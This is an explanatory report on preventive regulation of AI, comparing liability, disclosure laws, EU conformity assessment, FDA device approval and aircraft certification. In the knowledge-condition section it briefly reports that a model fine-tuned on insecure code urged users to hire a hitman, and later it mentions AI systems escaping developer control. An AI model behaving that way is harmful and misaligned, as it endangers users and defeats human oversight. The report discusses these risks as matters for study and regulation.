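# Preventive regulation of AI: certification, mandatory standards and the capacity regulators need

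## Rules that act before harm occurs

Preventive regulation requires safety measures, or proof of safety, before harm occurs. Airlines may carry passengers only in types of aircraft that an aviation authority has approved, and companies that sell toys in the United States must first have an independent laboratory test them. Lawmakers now apply this approach to artificial intelligence. AI in medical devices came under it early because those devices already had safety rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends it to AI itself, including the large models behind chatbots.

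Preventive rules can also apply after a product is sold. A rule that makes a hospital check its scanners every year is preventive because it applies even if no one has been injured. An outright ban is the most extreme preventive rule, since it keeps a product off the market however strong the evidence that it is safe.

### Liability, disclosure and promises

Suppose a firm writes a program that flags chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, so that a radiologist looks at them first. A hospital buys it. One night the program misses a collapsed lung, the X-ray stays in the queue until morning, and the delay harms the patient.

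Liability law applies after someone is hurt. An injured patient sues, and a court decides whether the firm or the hospital must pay. The prospect of paying for injuries gives a firm some reason to prevent them, but the firm decides for itself how much care is enough, and no outsider has to review that decision until someone gets hurt. Under preventive regulation, the outside review comes before any injury. The two can coexist, and one may reduce the need for the other. In *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Carnahan and Phelps (2018) advise agencies to consider whether product liability already deters firms when deciding how strict a check to require.

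A disclosure duty requires a firm to publish facts, such as the share of collapsed lungs that its program misses, but sets no minimum standard. A firm that truthfully reports missing one in three has complied, and hospitals must decide whether to avoid the program. Disclosure can still support preventive regulation by showing regulators where to look. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on the most capable AI models, proposes it for that purpose.

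In a voluntary commitment, a firm may promise exactly the tests that a law would demand, but it can rewrite or drop the promise, and usually no authority can enforce it. Anderljung and colleagues think voluntary certification may help but self-regulation is unlikely to be enough. Some of them worked for Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a short version of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call readers' suspicion of bias toward the companies "healthy". Strict rules can shield large firms from smaller rivals, so a call for government intervention does not necessarily go against those firms' interests, though it may appear to.

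Voluntary commitments are not always clearly separate from law. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but the European Commission presents the code as a practical way to comply with binding duties.

### The steps of a preventive regime

Carnahan and Phelps's *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (2018) describes a sequence of requirements, evidence, a decision, a formal statement of conformity and continued checks. Listing the person who judges the evidence separately and adding a sanction gives six things that a working regime needs: a requirement, evidence, a judge, a decision, monitoring and a sanction.

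A product can pass or fail a test only if there is a requirement to test it against. An incomplete requirement is nearly as bad as none and harder to notice. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element does not make the pot safe. Similarly, a requirement for the X-ray program might cover only patients who can stand in front of a fixed machine. The sickest patients lie in bed and a nurse wheels a portable machine to them, so the program could pass the test and still fail the patients for whom it matters most.

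Evidence that a firm complies with the rules comes from tests, inspections (which rely partly on professional judgement) and audits of records. Each supports a limited conclusion. For example, inspection results generally apply only to the items inspected or the batch they came from. A regime that requires no evidence relies on the firm's word that it complies.

Someone who understands the evidence and loses nothing by refusing approval then has to judge it. If nobody does, the files go unread and the regime becomes a paperwork requirement. Where private assessors judge the evidence, an accreditation body can check their competence and impartiality. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant international standard. Regular assessment by other accreditation bodies partly addresses this.

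The decision is a separate step because a test report cannot by itself prevent a sale. If a laboratory finds that the program misses a fifth of collapsed lungs, the firm can still sell it unless someone has the power to forbid the sale. A government institute that tests AI models but cannot block their release is in much the same position as that laboratory.

Monitoring is needed because the evidence behind a certificate goes out of date when the hospital buys new scanners, its patients change or the firm ships an update. Without further checks, the certificate may describe a product and a setting that no longer exist. The US Federal Communications Commission addresses this problem for radio transmitters by requiring its private certifiers to take samples of certified devices from suppliers or the market, retest them and report every year.

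Finally, without sanctions, honest firms bear costs that dishonest ones avoid. US rules for children's products combine independent testing with civil and criminal penalties, import checks and a recall system.

Later steps, such as penalties and recalls, can partly make up for weaker earlier ones. Carnahan and Phelps explain that regulators generally accept a supplier's own declaration when the consequences of a faulty product are low, penalties are suitable, or there is a good way to pull faulty products off the market. But a penalty cannot make up for a missing requirement, because nobody can show that the firm broke one, and a recall comes too late for a harm that is large and sudden.

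### Licence, approval, certification and conformity assessment

People often use these four words interchangeably, and Carnahan and Phelps warn in their guide for agencies that legal terms also vary and do not always match the international standards. All four apply to the X-ray program on its way from developer to hospital.

The developer first sets up a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and complaints. An outside auditor examines the system and issues a certificate. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Unlike a supplier's declaration, it comes from a body independent of both the maker and the user. The certificate in this case covers the organisation, and a firm with excellent procedures can still write a poor program.

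To sell in the EU, the firm must put the program itself through a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. Makers of many products may do this alone, but for diagnostic software like this, EU medical device law normally requires a notified body, an assessor authorised by a member state. The notified body examines the technical file and the clinical evidence and issues its own certificate. The firm then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Certification can therefore be one part of a conformity assessment. No government authority has ruled on this program, although one did authorise the notified body.

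In the United States the firm faces approval regulation: it may not sell the program until an authority, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has judged the evidence. (The FDA reserves the word "approval" for its most demanding route and "clears" most image-reading software, but both fit the general meaning.)

At the hospital, the radiologist who uses the program holds a medical licence, and in most countries the hospital needs one too. A licence gives a person or firm legal permission to carry on an activity, and an authority can withdraw it for bad conduct. If the radiologist signs off the program's results without looking at the images, the medical board can withdraw the radiologist's licence while other hospitals keep using the program. A program can also lose its certificate without any doctor losing a licence.

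The distinction matters for AI policy because proposals to "license AI" can mean either. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences for deploying the most capable models and potentially for developing them. A licence to develop would apply to the company and its conduct, and could take effect before there is a finished model to test.

### Why a general-purpose model fits less easily

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many kinds of task and be built into many products. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Almost every step above is harder to carry out for such models.

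The X-ray program has an intended purpose, and product law relies heavily on that concept. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, a component fulfils a safety function if the intended purpose determined by its provider is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A general-purpose model has no purpose in this sense. The same model drafts letters, writes computer code and answers a parent's question about a cough, so it is unclear which tests it should pass. The developer also doesn't have a full list of what the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues point out that researchers have repeatedly drawn new capabilities out of existing models by training them further, connecting them to tools or wording requests differently.

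Even narrow software can be used for a purpose its makers never considered. In a case cited in the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, researchers used a drug-discovery system to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A regulator would have learned little about that use from a certificate for drug discovery.

The second difficulty is that AI models change after release, while product rules work best when the product stays the same. When the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, a firm may keep selling a type and model of system already on the market as long as its design stays unchanged, but a significant change triggers the full duties, including conformity assessment. A general-purpose model seldom stays unchanged for long, because its developer updates it and customers train it further on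 their own data or give it new tools. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities appears. That helps only while someone still controls the model. If the developer has published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone may hold a copy and a recall will not reach every copy.

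Third, other firms build the model into their products. The X-ray firm, for example, might build its program on a general-purpose model that it rents from a large developer. Neither company would hold all the evidence an assessor would want, because the developer may not know that a hospital relies on the model at night, while the X-ray firm cannot examine the model's training and may learn of an update only when its results shift. Supervision is also divided. The European Union gives its AI Office, part of the European Commission, exclusive charge of systems that a company builds on its own model or on one from another company in the same group, with exceptions for fields that have their own supervisors. Because the X-ray firm and the developer are separate companies, the AI Office would oversee the model and national authorities would oversee the program.

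One response is to regulate what the developer does as well as the finished product. Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers assess dangerous capabilities, let outside experts examine the model, match the conditions of release to the risk they find, and keep monitoring the model after release. They expected this to burden only a handful of companies, because training a frontier model was likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The proposals cover evidence, outside scrutiny, a decision and monitoring reasonably well, but the requirement is weak, since a regulator could follow every step and still not know how much risk is too much. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which capabilities count as "sufficiently dangerous", and that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a law.

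### The EU AI Act and the main authorities

The AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to regulate AI preventively. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, the second level, must meet safety requirements and undergo a conformity assessment before sale. A system can be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs outside assessment (the X-ray program would qualify), or because it serves a listed use such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can currently need an outside assessor. The EU has postponed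 the high-risk rules to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. The third level carries transparency duties; for instance, providers of systems that generate content must mark it as AI-made. The Act leaves the remaining systems largely unregulated. General-purpose models have a separate chapter. Its duties began to apply in August 2025, at first without fines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

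These are the bodies that do most of the work, in Europe and elsewhere:

- The AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Where an AI system under its supervision needs outside assessment before sale, the Commission is responsible for that as well.
- Market surveillance authorities, which are national bodies, check most other AI systems on the EU market and can order corrections or withdrawal.
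- Notified bodies assess products before sale where EU law requires an outsider. Many are private companies.
- Sector regulators cover one field each, such as the FDA for medical devices in the United States, or the Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency for aircraft.
- CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, took the name CAISI in 2025 and has since become CAISSI, the name in Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026). It has no licensing power of its own, though the US government held back some models in 2026 by other means. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described it as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research.
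- The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government and likewise cannot forbid a release.

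## When prevention does better than liability or disclosure

Preventive rules cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so a government needs a reason to prefer them to lawsuits or published reports. Much of the reasoning goes back to the economist Steven Shavell. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) asked when society should control accident risks by making firms pay for harm and when it should regulate firms directly.

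### Shavell's four conditions

The answer depends on four things:

- Who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, while regulation gives it to an authority.
- Whether the firm can pay. It cannot lose more than it owns, so any harm beyond that costs it nothing.
- Whether the firm can escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know what hurt them, may be unable to prove it, or may each have lost too little to sue.
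- What each system costs to run. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, whereas a regulator also has to check firms that would never have hurt anyone.

Regulation does better than liability when firms cannot pay damages or are unlikely to be sued, but liability does better when firms know more than regulators and regulation is expensive to run. Shavell thought existing practice broadly fits this pattern, since courts handle most everyday accidents and regulators handle serious hazards to health or the environment.

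Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets is about to release an AI model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $50 million precaution would remove the risk.

- Expected harm: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million
- Cost of the precaution: $50 million
- Developer's expected liability: 1% × $2 billion = $20 million

The precaution is worth twice its price to society, but the developer would spend $50 million to avoid an expected loss of $20 million. If the disaster happens, the developer goes bankrupt and the victims bear the other $8 billion in losses. A developer that cares only about money therefore skips the precaution, even if it understands the risk perfectly and is sure to lose in court. For liability alone to make the precaution worth buying, the developer would need at least $5 billion in assets.

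Liability may not deter even a developer that can pay for the harm it causes. A developer with $10 billion could compensate everyone, but if the victims have only a 40% chance of winning, its expected liability is $40 million and it still saves money by taking no precautions.

A rule that requires the precaution solves both problems if the regulator chooses the right one. Suppose the regulator knows less than the developer and half the time picks a useless measure that costs the same. The rule then costs $50 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it has no net benefit. If the regime costs another $10 million to run, the regulator has to be right 60% of the time to break even.

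### How well the conditions fit AI

The hardest condition for supporters of preventive regulation to meet is that regulators know enough. According to Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, most of what governments know about the most advanced models is what companies have chosen to tell them. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against public science. But outside researchers cannot rebuild the largest AI models, and trade secrets and confidentiality agreements cover the details. Regulators are also short of experts. These problems favour liability, which leaves decisions about precautions to the party that knows most.

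Developers don't know all the dangers of their own models, though. Hadfield describes an experiment in which researchers trained a publicly available model further on examples of insecure computer code. The model produced insecure code, as expected, but it also suggested that users unhappy with their spouses hire a hitman. The threat of a lawsuit does little to prevent behaviour that a developer has not thought to look for. A regulator that collected reports from every developer might learn of a danger that one company had found and the others had not tested for. This is part of Hadfield's case for a confidential national register of frontier models.

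On balance, the knowledge condition still counts against prevention, but mainly against rules that prescribe specific precautions. A rule that requires the developer to produce evidence of safety uses the developer's knowledge, although someone in government still has to understand the evidence.

Some developers can pay far more than others. Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, could pay for the $10 billion disaster in the example, so liability remains largely effective against a company of that size unless the harm is on the scale of a pandemic. A start-up, or a small group that publishes a model's weights for free, could pay far less. A high stock-market value may also overstate what a developer could pay, because much of that value rests on expected profits that a disaster would wipe out.

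Compulsory insurance is one remedy. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours it over letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. Insurance would cover harm only up to the policy limit. An authority would also have to check, before anything went wrong, that every developer had bought a policy, so compulsory insurance is itself a preventive rule.

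An AI developer's chance of avoiding a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of young people. In such cases the victim and the product are known, and a record of the conversations may survive. A hospital whose computers fail after a cyberattack would have a much weaker case, because it may never learn which model the attackers used or whether they could have managed without one.

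A regulator of frontier models has only a few developers to supervise, so its running costs are small compared with harms of this size. Liability may well be the better tool for many ordinary AI products, because there are far more sellers to check, the harm from each product is smaller, and an injured customer can usually identify the seller.

In Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk to the right level, and using both is generally better. A rule can make a firm take the precautions the regulator knows about, and the threat of a lawsuit gives the firm a reason to take those that only the firm knows about. This works only if a firm that has obeyed the rule can still be held liable.

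### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Disclosure is the main alternative to preventive approval of frontier models in American state law. *California SB 53* became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and an amendment the following March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

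The amended New York law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and place the heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage in certain ways, such as through a cyberattack. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

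The main differences, several of which come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, are these:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and share the cost of oversight |
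| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |

New York's final law also lacks the outside audits that earlier drafts contained, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports. In November 2026 the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

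Neither law says how safe a model has to be. An analysis by the California State Assembly called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". The developer writes its own framework and faces a penalty for breaking it, which gives some legal force to what used to be a voluntary promise. This gives developers an incentive to promise little, because a developer with fewer commitments has fewer to break. A developer may also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

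The penalties are small compared with the cost of serious precautions. Suppose the developer in the example had promised the $50 million precaution in its framework and then skipped it. A fine of $1 million, even if it were certain, would raise its expected loss only from $20 million to $21 million. The $10 million fine that New York originally set for a first violation would have raised it to $30 million. Prosecutors might find several violations, and bad publicity would add to the loss, but both figures are far below the $50 million the precaution would cost.

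Disclosure also depends on readers who can act on what they learn, as a hospital can when it chooses an X-ray program. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer, so reading its reports would not have protected them. State officials will read the reports too, but neither law lets them block a model's release on the grounds that it is dangerous.

The laws do produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53's purpose as making companies, which hold much of the expertise, show their practices so that lawmakers can use the results to write better rules. Published frameworks could also help injured people prove in court what a developer knew or promised. That help is limited because both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and the RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, though it leaves their existing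 rights alone.

Some companies that supported disclosure laws now want stronger regulation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, backed the state laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* stated in June 2026 that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". Its reason was the speed of AI progress. Models could barely write code a few years earlier, but in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Disclosure leads to safety only after someone reads the reports, draws a conclusion and passes a law, and several more generations of models may be in use by then. Anthropic therefore wants independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous releases. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also want outside testing before release, according to *AI's biggest rivals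 converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

The argument about speed does not depend on who makes it, and people outside the companies have also called for more regulation. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the last step. Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored New York's amendment in the state Senate, has introduced another bill there, also titled *An Act to amend the general business law*. It would require developers' frameworks to meet minimum standards, which the state would have until July 2028 to write.

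### Objections to preventive rules

The harms may be too uncertain for anyone to write sensible rules. In the worked example, the precaution is worth its cost only if the chance of disaster is at least 0.5%, and experts' estimates of that chance differ by far more than half a percentage point. Hadfield points out that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing, yet Bengio and Hinton consider AI a threat to humanity's existence and LeCun thinks that idea is ridiculous. Ziosi and colleagues add that a government that acts too early may get stuck with rules that don't work.

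Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and argues that it should do the same for severe AI risks. This would help with estimating the size of the harm, but less with estimating its probability, which matters just as much. Liability has the same difficulty, because a developer deciding how much to spend on avoiding lawsuits also has to guess that probability, and a court has to decide afterwards how much care was reasonable.

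Delay is a more concrete drawback, and the best-known evidence comes from medicines. In 1962 the US Congress began to require proof that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half. Around the same time, the physician William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that many drugs had reached British patients years earlier, a gap that became known as the "drug lag". Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also occurred in other countries, so the law could not be the only cause. Still, regulators have a reason to be slow, because patients injured by an approved drug are easier to identify and publicize than patients who died waiting for one.

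The cost of delay can easily exceed the benefit of a precaution. Suppose the model in the example would be worth $1 billion a year more to its users than the models they already have. Each week of delay then costs about $19 million, so a three-week review cancels the $50 million that society gains from the precaution. If the possible harm were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the gain would cover a delay of almost a year. The drug-lag argument is therefore strong against slow reviews of moderately risky products and much weaker where the possible harm is enormous.

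People waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment. But delaying a model can still be dangerous, because a model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps the people who repair them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of self-driving cars, which meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. They want regulators to ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations.

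Preventive rules may also protect the firms that are already ahead. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government power to block releases, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance.

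The usual solution is to exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's proposal covers only those that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. But an exemption based on revenue leaves out the developers least able to pay for a disaster, for whom liability works worst. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need another law. Basing the duties on what a model can do would close this gap, but it would burden some small firms.

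Kapoor and colleagues raise a broader objection. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what controls on a few developers' releases can achieve. They favour a wide range of defences and call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. In the worked example, if hospitals and banks could recover quickly enough to limit the disaster's cost to $4 billion, the expected harm would fall to $40 million and the $50 million precaution would no longer be worth buying. Resilience also reduces harm regardless of who built or uses the model, including foreign developers and people using copies of published weights.

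Resilience takes time to build, however. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure in the United States faster than people can guard against the risks. Resilience may also need preventive rules in other industries. Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can easily buy the ingredients of a virus, and a government that required this would be regulating DNA suppliers before harm occurs. Anthropic considers resilience plans less developed for AI systems that escape their developers' control than for biological and cyber risks. Until that changes, the case for acting before release is stronger for loss of control than for risks that society already has some means of absorbing.

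## Approval before sale: medical devices and aircraft

Makers of medicines, medical devices and aircraft have to show that a product is safe before they sell it, and several proposals for AI take the FDA as their model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how that model works and whether it would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a regulator's power to require a firm to test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and then to decide from the test data whether the firm may take that step.

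A regulator can have the power to demand test results without the power to control who enters the market, or the reverse. A 2023 US executive order required developers of powerful AI models to report certain test results, but it did not make release depend on them. A city that caps the number of taxis controls entry to the market without requiring any experiments.

### How a veto produces evidence

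Suppose the firm with the X-ray program expects to earn $30 million from it. A clinical study would cost $2 million, and the firm thinks it has an 80% chance of a good result. If the firm may sell the program anyway, the study costs money and might produce a bad result that puts hospitals off. If the FDA requires a good result before sale, the firm earns nothing without the study and can expect 80% × $30 million − $2 million = $22 million with it, so it runs the study.

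A veto also discourages firms from submitting weak products. A firm that privately gives its program a 5% chance of a good result would expect to earn $1.5 million from a $2 million study, so it drops the program before the regulator sees it. But this effect depends on how well the test screens out poor programs. If a poor program has a 50% chance of passing, its maker can expect a $13 million profit after paying for the study, so the regulator will see many poor programs and pass half of them.

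Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug companies also have a longer-term incentive to keep the regulator's trust. These companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable company needs approval for its next product. AI developers probably have the same incentive, since customers move quickly to newer models.

### Three routes to the US device market

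The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how much evidence a maker needs. The table combines the rules in the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* with a count of 903 AI-enabled devices from *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025). Another two devices in that count were exempt from review.

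| Route | Typical device | What the maker must show | AI devices, to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | High risk (Class III), such as one that keeps a patient alive | Scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, that the device is reasonably safe and effective | 2 |
| 510(k) | Moderate risk (most of Class II) and some low-risk devices | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market | 877 |
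| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with no equivalent on the market | The FDA's general rules, with special ones if needed, are enough to make this new kind of device reasonably safe and effective | 22 |

Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law, the maker chooses a comparison device, called a predicate. As the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* explains, the agency first checks that both devices have the same intended use. If their technology differs, it asks whether the differences raise new kinds of safety questions, and then whether the data show the new device to be as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA usually decides within 90 days and does not normally inspect the factory first. A maker whose device fails can apply again with more data or try another route.

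Most AI devices qualify for this route because the FDA considers their risk moderate and a predicate usually exists. The first program to flag collapsed lungs, for example, might have needed a De Novo request. Once the FDA had granted it, later programs for the same purpose could name the first as their predicate.

Each product only has to match an earlier one, so performance can decline from one product to the next. Suppose the first program catches 92% of collapsed lungs and each successor catches two percentage points fewer than the one before, a gap too small for its test to detect. The fifth successor catches 82%, though every comparison looked acceptable. The FDA can prevent this by setting a minimum performance level for the whole category. Where it does not, weak evidence for one product can carry over to the next. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*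 raises this concern about AI devices in particular.

A 510(k) submission also doesn't necessarily require a study in patients. For many AI devices, bench tests or tests on stored images can be enough. The FDA can still refuse clearance, but that power gives firms no reason to produce more evidence than the agency demands.

### Updating an approved model

Makers want to improve AI programs after sale, but device law normally requires a new application for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed a way to avoid repeated applications, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes in its application, and the FDA authorises them along with the device.

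The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. For the X-ray program they might look like this:

- **Description of modifications.** The firm will retrain the program on images from two new makes of portable scanner.
- **Modification protocol.** The firm sets out how it will collect images, retrain, test and release the new version, with pass marks fixed in advance. The new version must catch at least 92% of collapsed lungs in images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and it must do no worse than before on the old scanners.
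- **Impact assessment.** The firm weighs the benefits against the risks, for example that the program improves on portable scanners but gets worse for patients with rare conditions, and explains how the tests would reveal this.

If the retrained program passes, the firm can release it without asking the FDA again. If it catches only 90%, the firm may not release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order. A rival that names the program as its predicate must compare its own product with the version from before the planned changes, unless the FDA has since cleared the updated version in a new application.

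The plan works well for a program with one task, because the firm can say in advance what will change and what counts as success. A developer that expects its next general-purpose model to gain abilities nobody has yet identified could not specify either. It could still promise to repeat a fixed set of safety tests after each update, which would catch a decline in the areas they cover.

### The record of AI-enabled devices

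The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The agency compiles the list from public information, so it may omit some devices.

Windecker and colleagues read the public summaries of the 903 devices listed by August 2024. Of these summaries, 505 (56%) reported a study of clinical performance, 218 (24%) stated that there had been none, and the other 180 did not mention whether there had been one. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomised trials, and 41 were other prospective studies, meaning that researchers planned them before following patients. At least 193 used past records, and for more than half of the 505 the summary did not give the design. Fewer than a third reported results separately for men and women.

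A study of stored X-rays can show that a program recognises a collapsed lung, but not that radiologists respond to the program's flag sooner or that patients recover more often. The FDA may have seen data that the public summary leaves out, but hospitals and outside researchers have to rely on the summary.

Recalls offer a partial check on whether devices cleared on weak evidence later have problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices (6.3%). The makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance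 and medical specialty, the study found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

A later analysis found weaker evidence that devices without a clinical study are recalled more often. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied. Makers had recalled 43 of them. The raw figures resemble the earlier result, with recalls affecting 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of devices with one. But Ren and colleagues also accounted for whether a device included hardware. Makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were only software. In the full statistical model, devices whose summaries did not mention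 a clinical study had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference. Ren and colleagues still count this as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the true ratio was above 1.

Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their larger figure. A scanner with an AI feature can be recalled for a faulty power supply, and a clinical study of the AI would not have prevented that recall. Together, the two studies make it plausible that clinical testing prevents some recalls, but they do not establish how many.

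Recalls are also an imperfect measure of safety. A maker can recall a device only after someone notices a fault, and a radiologist who overlooks a collapsed lung may never learn that the program missed it too. Makers can also repair software through ordinary updates, which Lee and colleagues could not count. A firm that monitors its products closely may therefore have more recalls than a careless one. This may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, although Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may have contributed. Recalls can identify particular faults that got through review, but a low recall rate does not show that review works. Recall rates also leave out useful products that review delayed or kept off the market.

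### Generative AI and the FDA

None of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI, which produces text or images. A program that can answer any question a patient types has no obvious predicate and no short list of right answers to test against. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that proposed an approach modeled on how medical schools train doctors. A device would first undergo benchmark tests outside the clinic, much as students sit exams, and its performance would then have to be confirmed in clinical use.

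*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions in the paper on which the FDA wants comments. The paper is not a rule or even a draft of one. One topic is whether developers of general-purpose models could use master files, which let a supplier give confidential information directly to the FDA. Such a file could help the X-ray firm that builds on a rented model, because the FDA could see evidence that the developer will not show its customers. However, the developer would have to agree and keep the file up to date.

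The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would get useful products to patients sooner, but drug companies have been slow to finish follow-up studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had committed to. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to finish a study that might hurt sales, unless permission to sell expires without the results. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances of this kind for AI devices.

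### How authorities certify an aircraft

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate for a new design, and it must agree early with the aviation authority on what it has to prove to get one. It usually cannot get the design approved by comparing it with a rival's.

The process starts with the certification basis, the list of safety requirements that apply to the design. Most come from existing regulations. If the aircraft has a feature that they do not cover, the authority adds special conditions. A new version of an existing aircraft may keep some of the older requirements, which saves work but can carry old assumptions into a new design.

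The maker and the authority then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the maker will prove that the design meets each requirement. Calculation may be enough for some requirements, while others need laboratory or flight tests. The maker does most of the testing. The authority reviews the results, attends some tests and sends its own pilots to fly the aircraft. If satisfied, it issues the type certificate. Each aircraft built to the design also needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

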